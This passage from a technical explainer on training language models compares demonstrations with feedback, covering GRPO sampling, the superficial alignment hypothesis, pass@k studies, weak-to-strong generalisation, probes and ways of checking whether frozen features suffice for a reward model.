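Many demonstrations do not guarantee the right features either. One baseline for RAPL trained its encoder on 500 demonstrations by aligning frames that showed the same stage of the task. In the simpler simulations, it learned to recognise progress towards the goal, and it gave high rewards to robots that made progress while entering an area the person wanted them to avoid. This was at least partly because the training objective rewarded recognising the stage of the task and not the person's preference. Labels that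 marked the forbidden area might have worked much better.

None of these experiments shows which kind of input takes the least teaching time. Bobu and colleagues did not compare the methods that way. They gave the baseline at least as many recorded states as the trace method, but recording another state takes a person very little effort once the arm is moving. A better test would give each teacher an hour to use on traces, comparisons, numerical ratings or demonstrations, and then measure the reward on tasks where the missing feature matters.

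## Why worked examples often come before feedback in language models

People who give feedback on a language model's answers can only judge what it has already written, so they can't teach it an answer it would never produce by itself. A demonstration shows the model such an answer directly, much as a person can teach a robot a new movement by guiding its arm. Developers therefore usually begin with demonstrations, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and turn to feedback once the model gives good answers often enough.

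### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, samples 16 attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. If p = 0.0001, this is 0.16%, or about one group of attempts in 600. If demonstrations first raise p to 0.1, the chance is 81.5%.

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO does not change the model. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a single success among 16 attempts scores 3.9 and each failure scores −0.26, so training makes the successful answer more likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can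 Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems most likely to produce such groups are those the model most needs to learn.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on luck in this way, because the demonstration supplies the answer. The training signal is strongest for the tokens in the demonstration to which the model gave the lowest probability.

### Rare answers and missing features

Two models can have the same low success rate for different reasons. For example, each might solve one problem in 10,000. The first gets the answer right whenever it writes out its working, but it almost never does. The second guesses a four-digit number at random.

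A few worked examples could teach the first model a habit that would help it with new problems. The same examples would teach the second model what a solution looks like, and perhaps the answers to the training problems. On a new problem it would write plausible working but still guess the answer, unless training had also built features for doing the calculation. Reinforcement learning wouldn't help the second model much either, because when it guesses correctly, the update makes that particular number more likely, which is no use for the next problem.

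Writing out the working can also make up for a feature that the model lacks when it has to answer immediately. In the earlier example, the backbone computed nearly the same features for "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 91 prime?", so the output layer could hardly distinguish the questions. If the model first writes that 91 = 7 × 13, this text becomes part of the backbone's input, and the features at the next token can differ a great deal even though the backbone has not changed. A language model's out-of-span error therefore depends on what the model writes before it answers.

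### What pretraining has already taught

*LIMA* (2023) proposed that most models are like the first of these two. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses in a consistent style, taking some from online question-and-answer forums and writing the rest themselves.

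Chat responses are a favourable test for this idea because style counts for so much in them. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on tasks with checkable answers, using increasing numbers of examples. In school mathematics and questions that require several facts, about 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands.

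They also compared two versions of Llama-3 8B, one fine-tuned on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o judged each version's response to be better, and the remaining cases were ties.

| Test | *LIMA* examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct answers | 14.7 | 46.5 |
| School mathematics, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4 | 0.24 |
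| Multi-step questions, correct answers | 21 | 36 |
| Multi-step questions, preferred by GPT-4o | 20 | 57 |

In mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was wrong more often. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to that model's chatbot style. Training on comparisons from such a judge would push a model away from correct answers, and people who don't check the arithmetic might well make the same choices.

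Improvement over thousands of examples doesn't prove that the examples taught something new, since a model may need a lot of practice to use an existing ability reliably. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) therefore make the hypothesis measurable by counting the bits someone must add to a pretrained model to reach a given score. The addition can be a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a set of weight changes, whichever is shortest. The restated hypothesis is that a small addition is enough for many difficult tasks.

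Pretrained language models can often already solve school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of these problems, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Adding 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) to the largest, Olmo3-32B, raised its score to 72.2%. The best additions of about this size were mostly prompts with a few worked examples. Prompts don't change a model's weights, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. Adding 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much larger additions barely improved on that.

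But the examples could not replace pretraining. When the researchers applied the same methods to Olmo3-7B with random weights, its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version.

A task that needs little new information may still need more than a new final layer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever an output layer can learn on top of a frozen pretrained model. That knowledge was enough for safe and non-toxic answers but left a gap in school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the same method did poorly on GSM8K with Olmo3-7B, even though it required adding more to the model than better-performing methods did.

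They count knowledge as already learned even if it isn't linearly available. That is reasonable for their purpose, but anyone deciding which layers to train needs to distinguish knowledge that is linearly available from knowledge that isn't. A short prompt can start a calculation in the middle of the network that no reweighting of the final features would produce.

### Facts from after the cutoff

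Facts that did not exist during pretraining are a cleaner test, because the model can't have learned them. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama-3 8B's pretraining data. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the pretrained model and a version fine-tuned to answer multi-step questions about older facts. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

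| How the model received the facts | Pretrained, direct | Pretrained, two-step | Fine-tuned, direct | Fine-tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Further fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The event included in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Supervised fine-tuning can clearly add facts. The training examples included the direct questions, so high scores on those may only reflect memorisation, but the two-step questions were not among them. Comparing the model's own answers would rarely have supplied these facts, just as it would rarely supply the date the Berlin Wall fell.

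Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that learning to reason first helps a model absorb new facts. The table supports this when the fact is in the prompt, where accuracy on two-step questions rose by 44 points for the fine-tuned model and 22 for the pretrained one. When the facts came from further fine-tuning, the gains were much closer, at 28 and 25 points, and the fine-tuned model had simply started higher. It also scored 32% on direct questions before it received any of the facts, which suggests that some answers were easy to guess.

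These experiments don't show which layers stored the facts. An output layer could link a few questions to new names if the backbone gave each question distinct enough features, but the study did not test this.

### Reinforcement learning and the base model

Demonstrations are not always necessary. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, using automatic checks of its answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that many open projects then adopted this "zero" approach. It can work because strong pretrained models already solve some problems. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models they trained this way, had a success rate of about 10% on competition mathematics before this training. For code and problems with images, most open projects still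 start from a model with some instruction tuning, because the direct approach is unstable and less effective there.

Yue and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. They measure pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. If the trained model has learned to solve new kinds of problems, it should stay ahead of the pretrained "base model" even when both get hundreds of attempts. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B as GRPO training progressed. Both sets of problems come from the same collection.

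| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on new problems when the model had a single attempt at each, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved fewer of them than the base model. Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 steps. After that, the success rate rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new ones.

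Base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters caught up with or overtook versions trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Six common reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

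Guessing also raises scores when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The researchers therefore removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without showing any working, since these could be lucky guesses. They kept those that it usually got right this way, and read the solutions to the hardest of the remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are tiny, and the results for code are more convincing because a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests.

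Yue and colleagues also tested a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning written by its stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model at every k, even the largest. This fits the idea that worked examples can supply what sampling doesn't. However, the researchers compared published models whose training also differed in other ways, so the kind of data may not explain the whole difference.

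Even so, reinforcement learning may have changed more than the coefficients in the output layer. To raise the success rate on new problems from 10% to 25%, a model has to favour the right steps in contexts it has never encountered, which may well require changes to the backbone.

### Twenty problems near the limit

Cai, Fang and colleagues tried to extend the range of problems the base model could solve by adding a few demonstrations. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem and selected 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. The model needed more than 32 attempts to solve ten of them, and the other ten were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. A stronger model wrote solutions to all 20, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on these before running GRPO. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

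Cai, Fang and colleagues report that average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. They also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning without added demonstrations extended what a model could solve.

These models probably didn't learn much mathematics from 20 solutions per round. The stronger model was instructed to check its own work and try several lines of attack, so the models may mainly have learned a better way of working from its solutions. That could be enough to raise pass@256. A model with a success rate of 0.0001 on a problem has a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, while a model with a rate of 0.01 has a 92% chance. A problem can therefore move from "beyond the limit" to "solved" without any new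 feature. Training on the 20 solutions without reinforcement learning would show how much each part contributed.

By the same arithmetic, a pass@256 that stays flat shows that training did not make many very rare successes common, but it can't establish a permanent limit. The experiments on both sides used fairly small open models and short training runs compared with those behind today's leading systems.

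### When people judge the answers

All the studies in this dispute rewarded answers that passed an automatic check. Human feedback has the same basic limit, but it is less of a problem when every answer in a group is wrong. People can still prefer a wrong solution that sets up the problem correctly and makes a mistake at the end. If the model then writes more solutions like it, some may be fully correct. This works only if the model already makes some partial progress and people can recognise it.

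Human feedback has its own weakness, because the reward model makes errors. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had people compare the responses of two versions of a Llama 2 model on about 1,000 prompts. Their best reward model disagreed with the people on roughly 40% of the pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since people also disagree with one another.

A reward model that ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 60% of the time can easily miss rare successes. If its errors are independent and normally distributed, and only one of 16 attempts is correct, that attempt gets the highest score about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. An automatic check would pick it out every time. Starting with demonstrations should therefore matter at least as much for noisy human feedback as for automatic checks, because demonstrations make successes common enough for the errors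 to average out.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is another reason to begin with demonstrations. Raising a success rate from 0.0001 to 0.9 requires a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 8.0 from the starting model, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 requires only 1.8. In a summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra reports that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning makes later preference training more efficient. He attributes this partly to the smaller penalty and partly to the model having already learned the style, so that the weaker signal from preferences can improve its accuracy.

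Once a model writes reasonable answers, feedback on new ones can help more than further training on old comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this with summaries of online posts. The researchers first fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on demonstrations, and GPT-4o then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 26.2% of the time. Training with DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons raised this to 49.7%. In another version, the researchers trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the best and worst of each 25. This reached 56.1% with the same number of training steps.

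The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The researchers' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a limited set of comparisons is more useful when it trains a reward model first. This fits the earlier finding of Razin and colleagues that a reward head, which scores finished text, handles unfamiliar wording better than a model's own token probabilities do. But every run in the experiment started after supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback could have replaced the demonstrations.

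### Small hard sets and large easier ones

If demonstrations and feedback serve different purposes, they may need different data. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) studies this in a model simple enough to analyse. A small transformer receives inputs x paired with outputs w·x and must infer the hidden vector w in several steps, each meant to bring its estimate closer. Supervised training gives it the correct estimate at every step, while "outcome" training, which stands in for reinforcement learning, scores only the final estimate.

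Pretraining teaches the transformer how large a correction to make in each direction of the input. Suppose the inputs had variance a in some direction during pretraining and have variance s in the new task. With long prompts, each step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by approximately

1 − s/a

If a = 1 and s = 1.2, each step multiplies the error by −0.2, and after three steps the error has shrunk to 0.8% of its original size. If pretraining hardly covered the direction, say a = 0.1 and s = 1.1, each step multiplies the error by −10, and after three steps the error is a thousand times larger. Training on the final estimate then needs very small steps to stay stable. It works best on tasks the model partly learned in pretraining, and even then it needs a lot of data and many steps.

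Supervised training avoids this compounding because it corrects each step separately. It therefore gains most from examples in directions that pretraining covered badly, which are the examples the pretrained model performs poorly on. Directions that the examples don't cover keep their pretrained values, as in the full fine-tuning that Tahir and colleagues analysed. Examples that also vary slightly in well-learned directions can do harm by replacing good pretrained values with noisy estimates.

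In simulations with such interference, the error of supervised training first fell and then rose as the researchers added examples. When the interference was strong, the error never returned to its lowest value, even with a very large dataset. Outcome training kept improving with more data. A GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters showed the same contrast. Javanmard and colleagues therefore recommend supervised fine-tuning on a small set of hard examples, and reinforcement learning on large amounts of data that are not too hard.

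They acknowledge that they model reinforcement learning as regression. The training signal in their outcome stage is the difference between the final estimate and the correct one, which reveals the whole answer, while a real reward shows only how good an answer was. Their model also has no sampling, so nothing in it corresponds to 16 failed attempts. Their advice to avoid very hard problems agrees with the sampling argument, but for a different reason.

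It is also unclear how small the set of worked examples should be. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy in school mathematics kept improving up to the full 7,500 training examples. Their examples all came from the target task, so there may have been little interference, or the best size may have been larger than any they tried.

### Labels from a weaker model

Demonstrations and judgements need not be perfect if the model already has the right features. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and the fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-2 on a range of language tasks. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation, and researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Awano and Suzuki report in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) that it worked even with linear transfer, but worked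 better when every layer could change.

A student can end up more accurate than its teacher's labels. Suppose a teacher labels pairs of responses by accuracy but gets 30% of them wrong at random. The student has features for accuracy and length. The wrong labels favour neither long nor short responses, so over many pairs they cancel out, and the student learns to reward accuracy alone. It needs more labels than it would from a perfect teacher, about six times as many with a simple averaging method.

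Now suppose the teacher is wrong because it prefers long responses. These errors don't cancel, and the student can reproduce them with its length feature. Imperfect labels are therefore enough only if the student's features can express the target well but the teacher's mistakes only poorly. Burns and colleagues also had to stop training early, before the student began to fit the mistakes. People's errors are often systematic, like the preference for a chatbot style over correct arithmetic, so this condition is hard for human feedback to meet.

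Awano and Suzuki analyse a case where the student's features have to change. The reward is a sum of functions, one for each task, and each function depends on a single direction in the input. Pretraining has narrowed each task's direction to a smaller subspace but has not found it exactly. The student then trains on a specialist teacher's scores, using inputs that lie almost entirely in the subspace for the teacher's task.

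They prove that many of the student's neurons for that task turn towards the right direction, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size s of the subspace, not the size of the whole input. This number grows as s^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 input dimensions and a subspace of 100, it is on the order of 1,000 examples. Without the subspace, any method would need at least on the order of 10,000. So pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed to learn a feature, even when the model did not learn that feature during pretraining.

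The student also keeps its features for other tasks, provided they overlap little with the target's subspace and have more neurons than the target task does. In the same model, ordinary supervised fine-tuning damages features similar to the target's, even though its labels come from the true reward. But supervised fine-tuning here also differs in using inputs from all directions instead of the relevant subspace and in omitting a transformation of the teacher's scores. The other features may survive because of the narrower inputs, in which case accurate labels on the same inputs should do at least as well.

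The proof also requires a symmetric target, meaning that reversing the sign of its direction leaves the reward unchanged, and a teacher whose error is at most on the order of 1/√s. The theorem guarantees only that the student will match the teacher's level of error. It therefore explains how a model can learn from a reliable specialist with little training while keeping its other abilities, but not how GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on the task that GPT-2 had taught it.

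## Testing whether the features are there, and adding only what is missing

Changing the backbone takes more data than changing the final layer and can damage what the model learned in pretraining, so it makes sense to check first whether the frozen features are enough. A reward head has too many features for the robot's confidence test, so engineers have to rely on accuracy on new pairs. That accuracy can be low for several reasons besides a missing feature.

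### Linear probes

The most direct test is to train a linear probe on the comparisons themselves. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits such probes at each layer of its models. A probe at the last layer is a reward head on a frozen backbone, so its accuracy on new pairs measures linear transfer.

Mistakes in the evaluation can greatly inflate the result. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter language model on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a small nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. But the evaluator's test always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. The linear probe's test examples came from pairs it had trained on. The corrected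 scores are 64.7% for the evaluator and 61.5% for the probe.

A low score can also depend on where the probe is attached. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained linear reward heads on frozen models that process images and text. The preferred response was a real caption, and the rejected one was usually the same caption with a detail changed, such as a red fence made blue. The last layer was never the best place for the head. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a head six layers below the top scored 5.8 points higher than one on the last layer, though choosing the layer on the same benchmark slightly inflated that gain. A backbone may therefore compute a feature that its last layers discard or obscure, and moving the head takes much less computation than retraining.

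A high score doesn't show which features the head relies on. Li and colleagues trained two heads on different kinds of caption edits. The heads had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points when judging hallucinated details. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own probes, which measure preference information as a whole and can't separate, say, verbosity from refusals.

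### The gap between a probe and full fine-tuning

If full fine-tuning does much better than a probe on the same small labelled set, that suggests the frozen features are inadequate, but the gap also depends on the training examples. With 15,000 curated comparisons, Li and colleagues raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%, by unfreezing the backbone. With the edited captions, a head trained on frozen features did as well as full fine-tuning. An edited caption isolates one difference, much like a feature trace, whereas curated responses can differ in many ways at once. The head may therefore have found the useful direction more easily in the edited pairs.

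A badly chosen learning rate can also create a gap between two training methods. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at classifying unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning at first scored about two points higher. After the researchers selected the learning rates on separate validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which their test counts as equivalent. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate for their frozen and trained reward models, which may have made the frozen ones look worse than they were.

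The lack of a gap between full fine-tuning and the probe doesn't show that the features are there, either. With few examples, full fine-tuning may overfit or distort good features, and then do no better than the probe even if a feature is missing.

### Learning curves and rater agreement

If a head trained on a frozen model stops improving well below the level at which raters agree, more comparisons are unlikely to help. But over a narrow range of dataset sizes, a head can seem to have stopped improving when it hasn't. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), reward models trained on a tenth of the comparisons scored 62.4% on HH-RLHF and 69.5% on UltraFeedback, compared with 70.2% and 76.2% for models trained on all of them. Every model made two passes through its data, so the models with all the comparisons also trained for ten times as many steps, which may explain part of the gain.

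The level at which raters agree is not quite the ceiling for a model. Suppose two raters agree on 82% of pairs. This could happen because each of them independently makes a mistake 10% of the time:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A perfect model would then match a rater's choice 90% of the time. Alternatively, everyone might agree on 64% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 36%. Two raters would again agree 82% of the time (0.64 + 0.36/2), but a model that isn't told who is judging could match a rater's choice at most 82% of the time. Other patterns fall between these extremes, so the ceiling is somewhere from 82% to 90%.

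### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a team wants a reward model for answers to history questions. The numbers here are invented. The team trains a head on a frozen model, fine-tunes a second model in full on the same comparisons, and tests both on 2,000 new pairs. Raters agree with each other 82% of the time.

| Comparisons | Frozen head, agreement with raters (%) | Full fine-tuning, agreement with raters (%) |
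|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68 | 66 |
| 4,000 | 71 | 73 |
| 16,000 | 71 | 78 |

The frozen head is 11 points below the raters' agreement with each other and has stopped improving, which suggests more comparisons won't help. Noise in the judgements can't be the reason, because the other model reaches 78% on the same pairs. But the plateau doesn't prove a feature is missing. The head may have trained badly, which the team can check by running the convex fit until it converges. Or the task may need features from an earlier layer, or a nonlinear combination of features.

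The 7-point gap between the models is too large to be chance, since each score has a standard error of about one point. It suggests that full fine-tuning created a useful feature or made an existing one easier to use. But if accurate answers in the data tend to mention more dates, the backbone may have learned to count dates rather than to recognize accuracy. The team could test this on pairs in which the false answer has more dates than the true one.

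Rater noise also makes the gap look smaller than it is. If each rater independently mislabels 10% of pairs, a model that agrees with raters 71% of the time picks the better answer 76% of the time, and one that agrees 78% of the time picks it 85% of the time.

The fully fine-tuned model is still 4 points below the raters' agreement and up to 12 below the ceiling. Its curve is still rising, so more comparisons should help, but three data points are too few to tell where it will level off.

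A small nonlinear head on the frozen features would be a good next test. If it reached 77%, the backbone would already contain nearly everything that full fine-tuning used. If linear and nonlinear heads both stayed near 71% at every layer, a missing feature would be the more likely explanation. In Kirin's results, a nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%, a small gain of 3.3 points over the linear probe on the same pairs.

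### Scores that predict transfer without training

Someone choosing among dozens of pretrained models may not want to fine-tune them all. Transfer scores use labelled target examples to estimate which model will do best, without training the models on those examples.

LEEP (Log Expected Empirical Prediction) needs a source model that outputs probabilities for its own classes, as *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) explains. LEEP measures how often each target label occurs with each source class, uses those frequencies to predict the target labels, and averages the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

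For example, suppose a classifier for cats and trucks has to separate animals from vehicles, with equal numbers of photographs of each. It gives every animal a 90% probability of being a cat and every vehicle a 90% probability of being a truck. LEEP then gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the score is ln 0.82 = −0.20. If the source classes were unrelated to the target labels, the score would be ln 0.5 = −0.69.

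LogME works on the frozen features instead. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025), a survey, describes it as the log evidence of the labels under a linear model. The evidence is the probability of the observed labels averaged over all possible coefficients, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand, rather than calculated from only the best-fitting ones. Features that fit the labels with only a few specific coefficient values therefore score poorly, which guards against overfitting.

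Recent evaluations disagree about how well these scores work. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) compared LogME's ranking of 11 image models with their accuracy after fine-tuning. The rank correlation averaged 0.53 for models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 0.21 to 0.40 for models pretrained on four other datasets. The correlations were no better when the researchers trained only the head, which is the case LogME describes most directly, but they trained the heads for just two epochs, so the resulting accuracies may be a poor reference. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.83 for LogME on two sets of surgical videos. Another score, TransRate, tended to rank the better models lower.

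*Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) tested seven transferability scores, including LEEP and LogME, on random subsets of the same target data. With about 27 breast ultrasound images, LogME ranked a model pretrained on blood cells as the best source for some subsets and the worst for another. The scores agreed poorly with actual fine-tuning results even when they used all the training images. The fine-tuning rankings were also unstable, and on some tasks nearly all the models performed equally well, so their order meant little.

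Even a reliable ranking of models would not show whether the best model's frozen features are good enough, or whether it would beat training from scratch. Claßen and colleagues point out that current scores do not detect negative transfer. These evaluations also use classification labels rather than comparisons. For a single language model, training a head on the comparisons takes little compute and tests the features more directly.

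### Adding a small network beside the frozen features

If a feature does seem to be missing, an engineer can add to the frozen representation without changing it. REFINE, which Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, predicts

g(x) = v·φ(x) + u·h(x)

Here φ is the frozen representation and h is a small network that reads the raw input. Training on the target task sets h and the coefficients v and u. If the frozen features are good, h only has to learn what they leave out, but if they are useless, v can shrink towards zero and h can learn the task by itself.

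The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first task is to classify electronics reviews as positive or negative after pretraining on DVD reviews. The others use CIFAR-10, and the last two start from models pretrained on versions of it with deliberately wrong labels.

| Pretraining | No transfer | Linear probe | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD reviews | 68.52 | 66.06 | 66.56 | 70.34 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 56.58 | 38.93 | 43.14 | 54.40 |
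| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels randomised | 56.05 | 65.54 | 65.47 | 66.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% of labels randomised | 56.57 | 19.46 | 22.92 | 56.58 |

With the worst labels, the probe and LoRA fail badly, while REFINE does as well as a model without transfer. With better labels, REFINE keeps the benefit of pretraining. The result for the reviews is less certain because the no-transfer model's score varied by about 2.9 points between runs, which is more than REFINE's lead over that model.

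After pretraining on CIFAR-100, REFINE scored 2.2 points lower than training without transfer, so it did not prevent negative transfer there. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only how fast REFINE's error shrinks, so the error can still be somewhat larger on a particular dataset. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound is the standard rate for training from scratch plus a term of order p/n for estimating the coefficients of p frozen features from n examples.

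In another experiment, the backbone could not have contained the missing feature. Xu and colleagues used scGPT, a model pretrained on the gene activity of individual cells, to identify regions of a lymph node. The cells' positions matter for this task, but scGPT had never received them. With 1,000 labelled cells, a linear probe and a small adapter had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.24 to 0.29. A network trained from scratch with the positions scored about 0.47, and REFINE scored about 0.52.

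REFINE could also work with comparisons. Two answers with the same frozen features, such as answers that differ only in the date they give for the fall of the Berlin Wall, could receive different rewards if h produced different outputs for them. But a small network that starts from random weights is unlikely to learn historical accuracy from a few thousand comparisons. It should be more useful for simple properties of a text, or for information that the backbone never received.

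### Joining separately trained networks

An older approach takes the extra features from other pretrained networks. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) trained copies of the same image network on ImageNet with different random seeds and concatenated their features. Using ten networks instead of one raised accuracy on ImageNet itself from 75.6% to 78.4%. A linear probe on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, improved much more, from 37.9% to 49.7%.

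The copies had evidently learned different features, even though they performed almost equally well on ImageNet. Zhang and Bottou argue that training keeps features that help with the source task and tends to drop those that seem redundant, even though a later task may need them. Four copies trained together as one network scored 41.9% on iNaturalist, compared with 46.6% for four trained separately.

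If joining another network's features to the original ones lowers the best loss that a linear head can achieve, the original features lacked something the head could use. With limited data, one should measure this loss on held-out examples, since extra features make overfitting easier. Using features from ten networks means estimating ten times as many coefficients, which is a serious problem when people provide only a few hundred comparisons.

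Fine-tuning the joined network all at once worked very poorly. Zhang and Bottou had better results when they fine-tuned each network separately, froze them all and then trained a final layer on the joined features. The closest recent example for preference data is R2M, described earlier, which combines a reward model's hidden state with the policy's hidden states.

### Low-rank updates and selected layers

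LoRA's update to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it can change the backbone in only a limited number of directions. At rank 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA is often enough. Yang and colleagues used it for the reward models that beat frozen ones on large datasets. *AdaMame* (2026) reports slightly higher accuracy for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, 60.6% against 59.2%, for a small model trained on worked examples of multilingual reasoning.

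LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trained language models on rewards from other language models that graded answers against a rubric. With the best reward and the same amount of compute, full fine-tuning scored 0.330 and LoRA 0.295. LoRA scored 0.295 with all three rewards tested, so better feedback did not improve its score. The paper suggests that LoRA had too little capacity. However, LoRA's answers were also a quarter to half as long on average, and an unsuitable learning rate could have contributed.

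How much each layer changes during training is a poor guide to choosing which layers to train. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, found that early layers of a small image network changed less than later ones even when training started from random weights, so a small change doesn't show that a layer was already suitable. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network on random labels, its features changed more than they did for real tasks because the network was losing useful structure.

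The evidence from preference data is mixed. Zhu, Xie and colleagues got most of the benefit from the first layer, while Chaudhury traced the effect to a middle layer. For now, an engineer has to try several choices of layer on held-out comparisons.

### The order of the tests

It is sensible to start with the cheapest test and stop as soon as a result is good enough:

1. Have several people judge the same pairs to estimate the ceiling. Set aside test pairs whose prompts don't appear in training, including some that break likely correlations, such as long false answers.
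2. Fit a linear head on the frozen features at several layers, with increasing numbers of comparisons. If it comes close to the ceiling, or is still improving quickly, keep the backbone frozen. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) goes further and uses probes of this kind to label additional pairs.
3. If the curve is flat and too low, try a small nonlinear head and pairs that vary the suspected feature.
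4. If that fails, train the backbone on the same comparisons, first with LoRA and then in full, and tune the learning rate for each. Check that any gain also appears on the pairs that break correlations.

When a model has to write the answers, measuring its success rate over many samples also helps, because people can't prefer a good answer that the model never produces.

The history team doesn't yet have a strong case for labelled data, because full fine-tuning on comparisons is still improving accuracy. Suppose instead that accuracy stayed at 78% after the team doubled its comparisons, and that most of the remaining errors involved wrong dates. The team could then mark the dates in 500 answers as right or wrong, train the backbone on these labels and refit the head on the original comparisons. For a fair test, it should also spend the same number of hours collecting extra comparisons about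 dates and train a second model on those. If the labels improved accuracy on new questions about dates clearly more than the extra comparisons did, collecting more labelled data would be justified.
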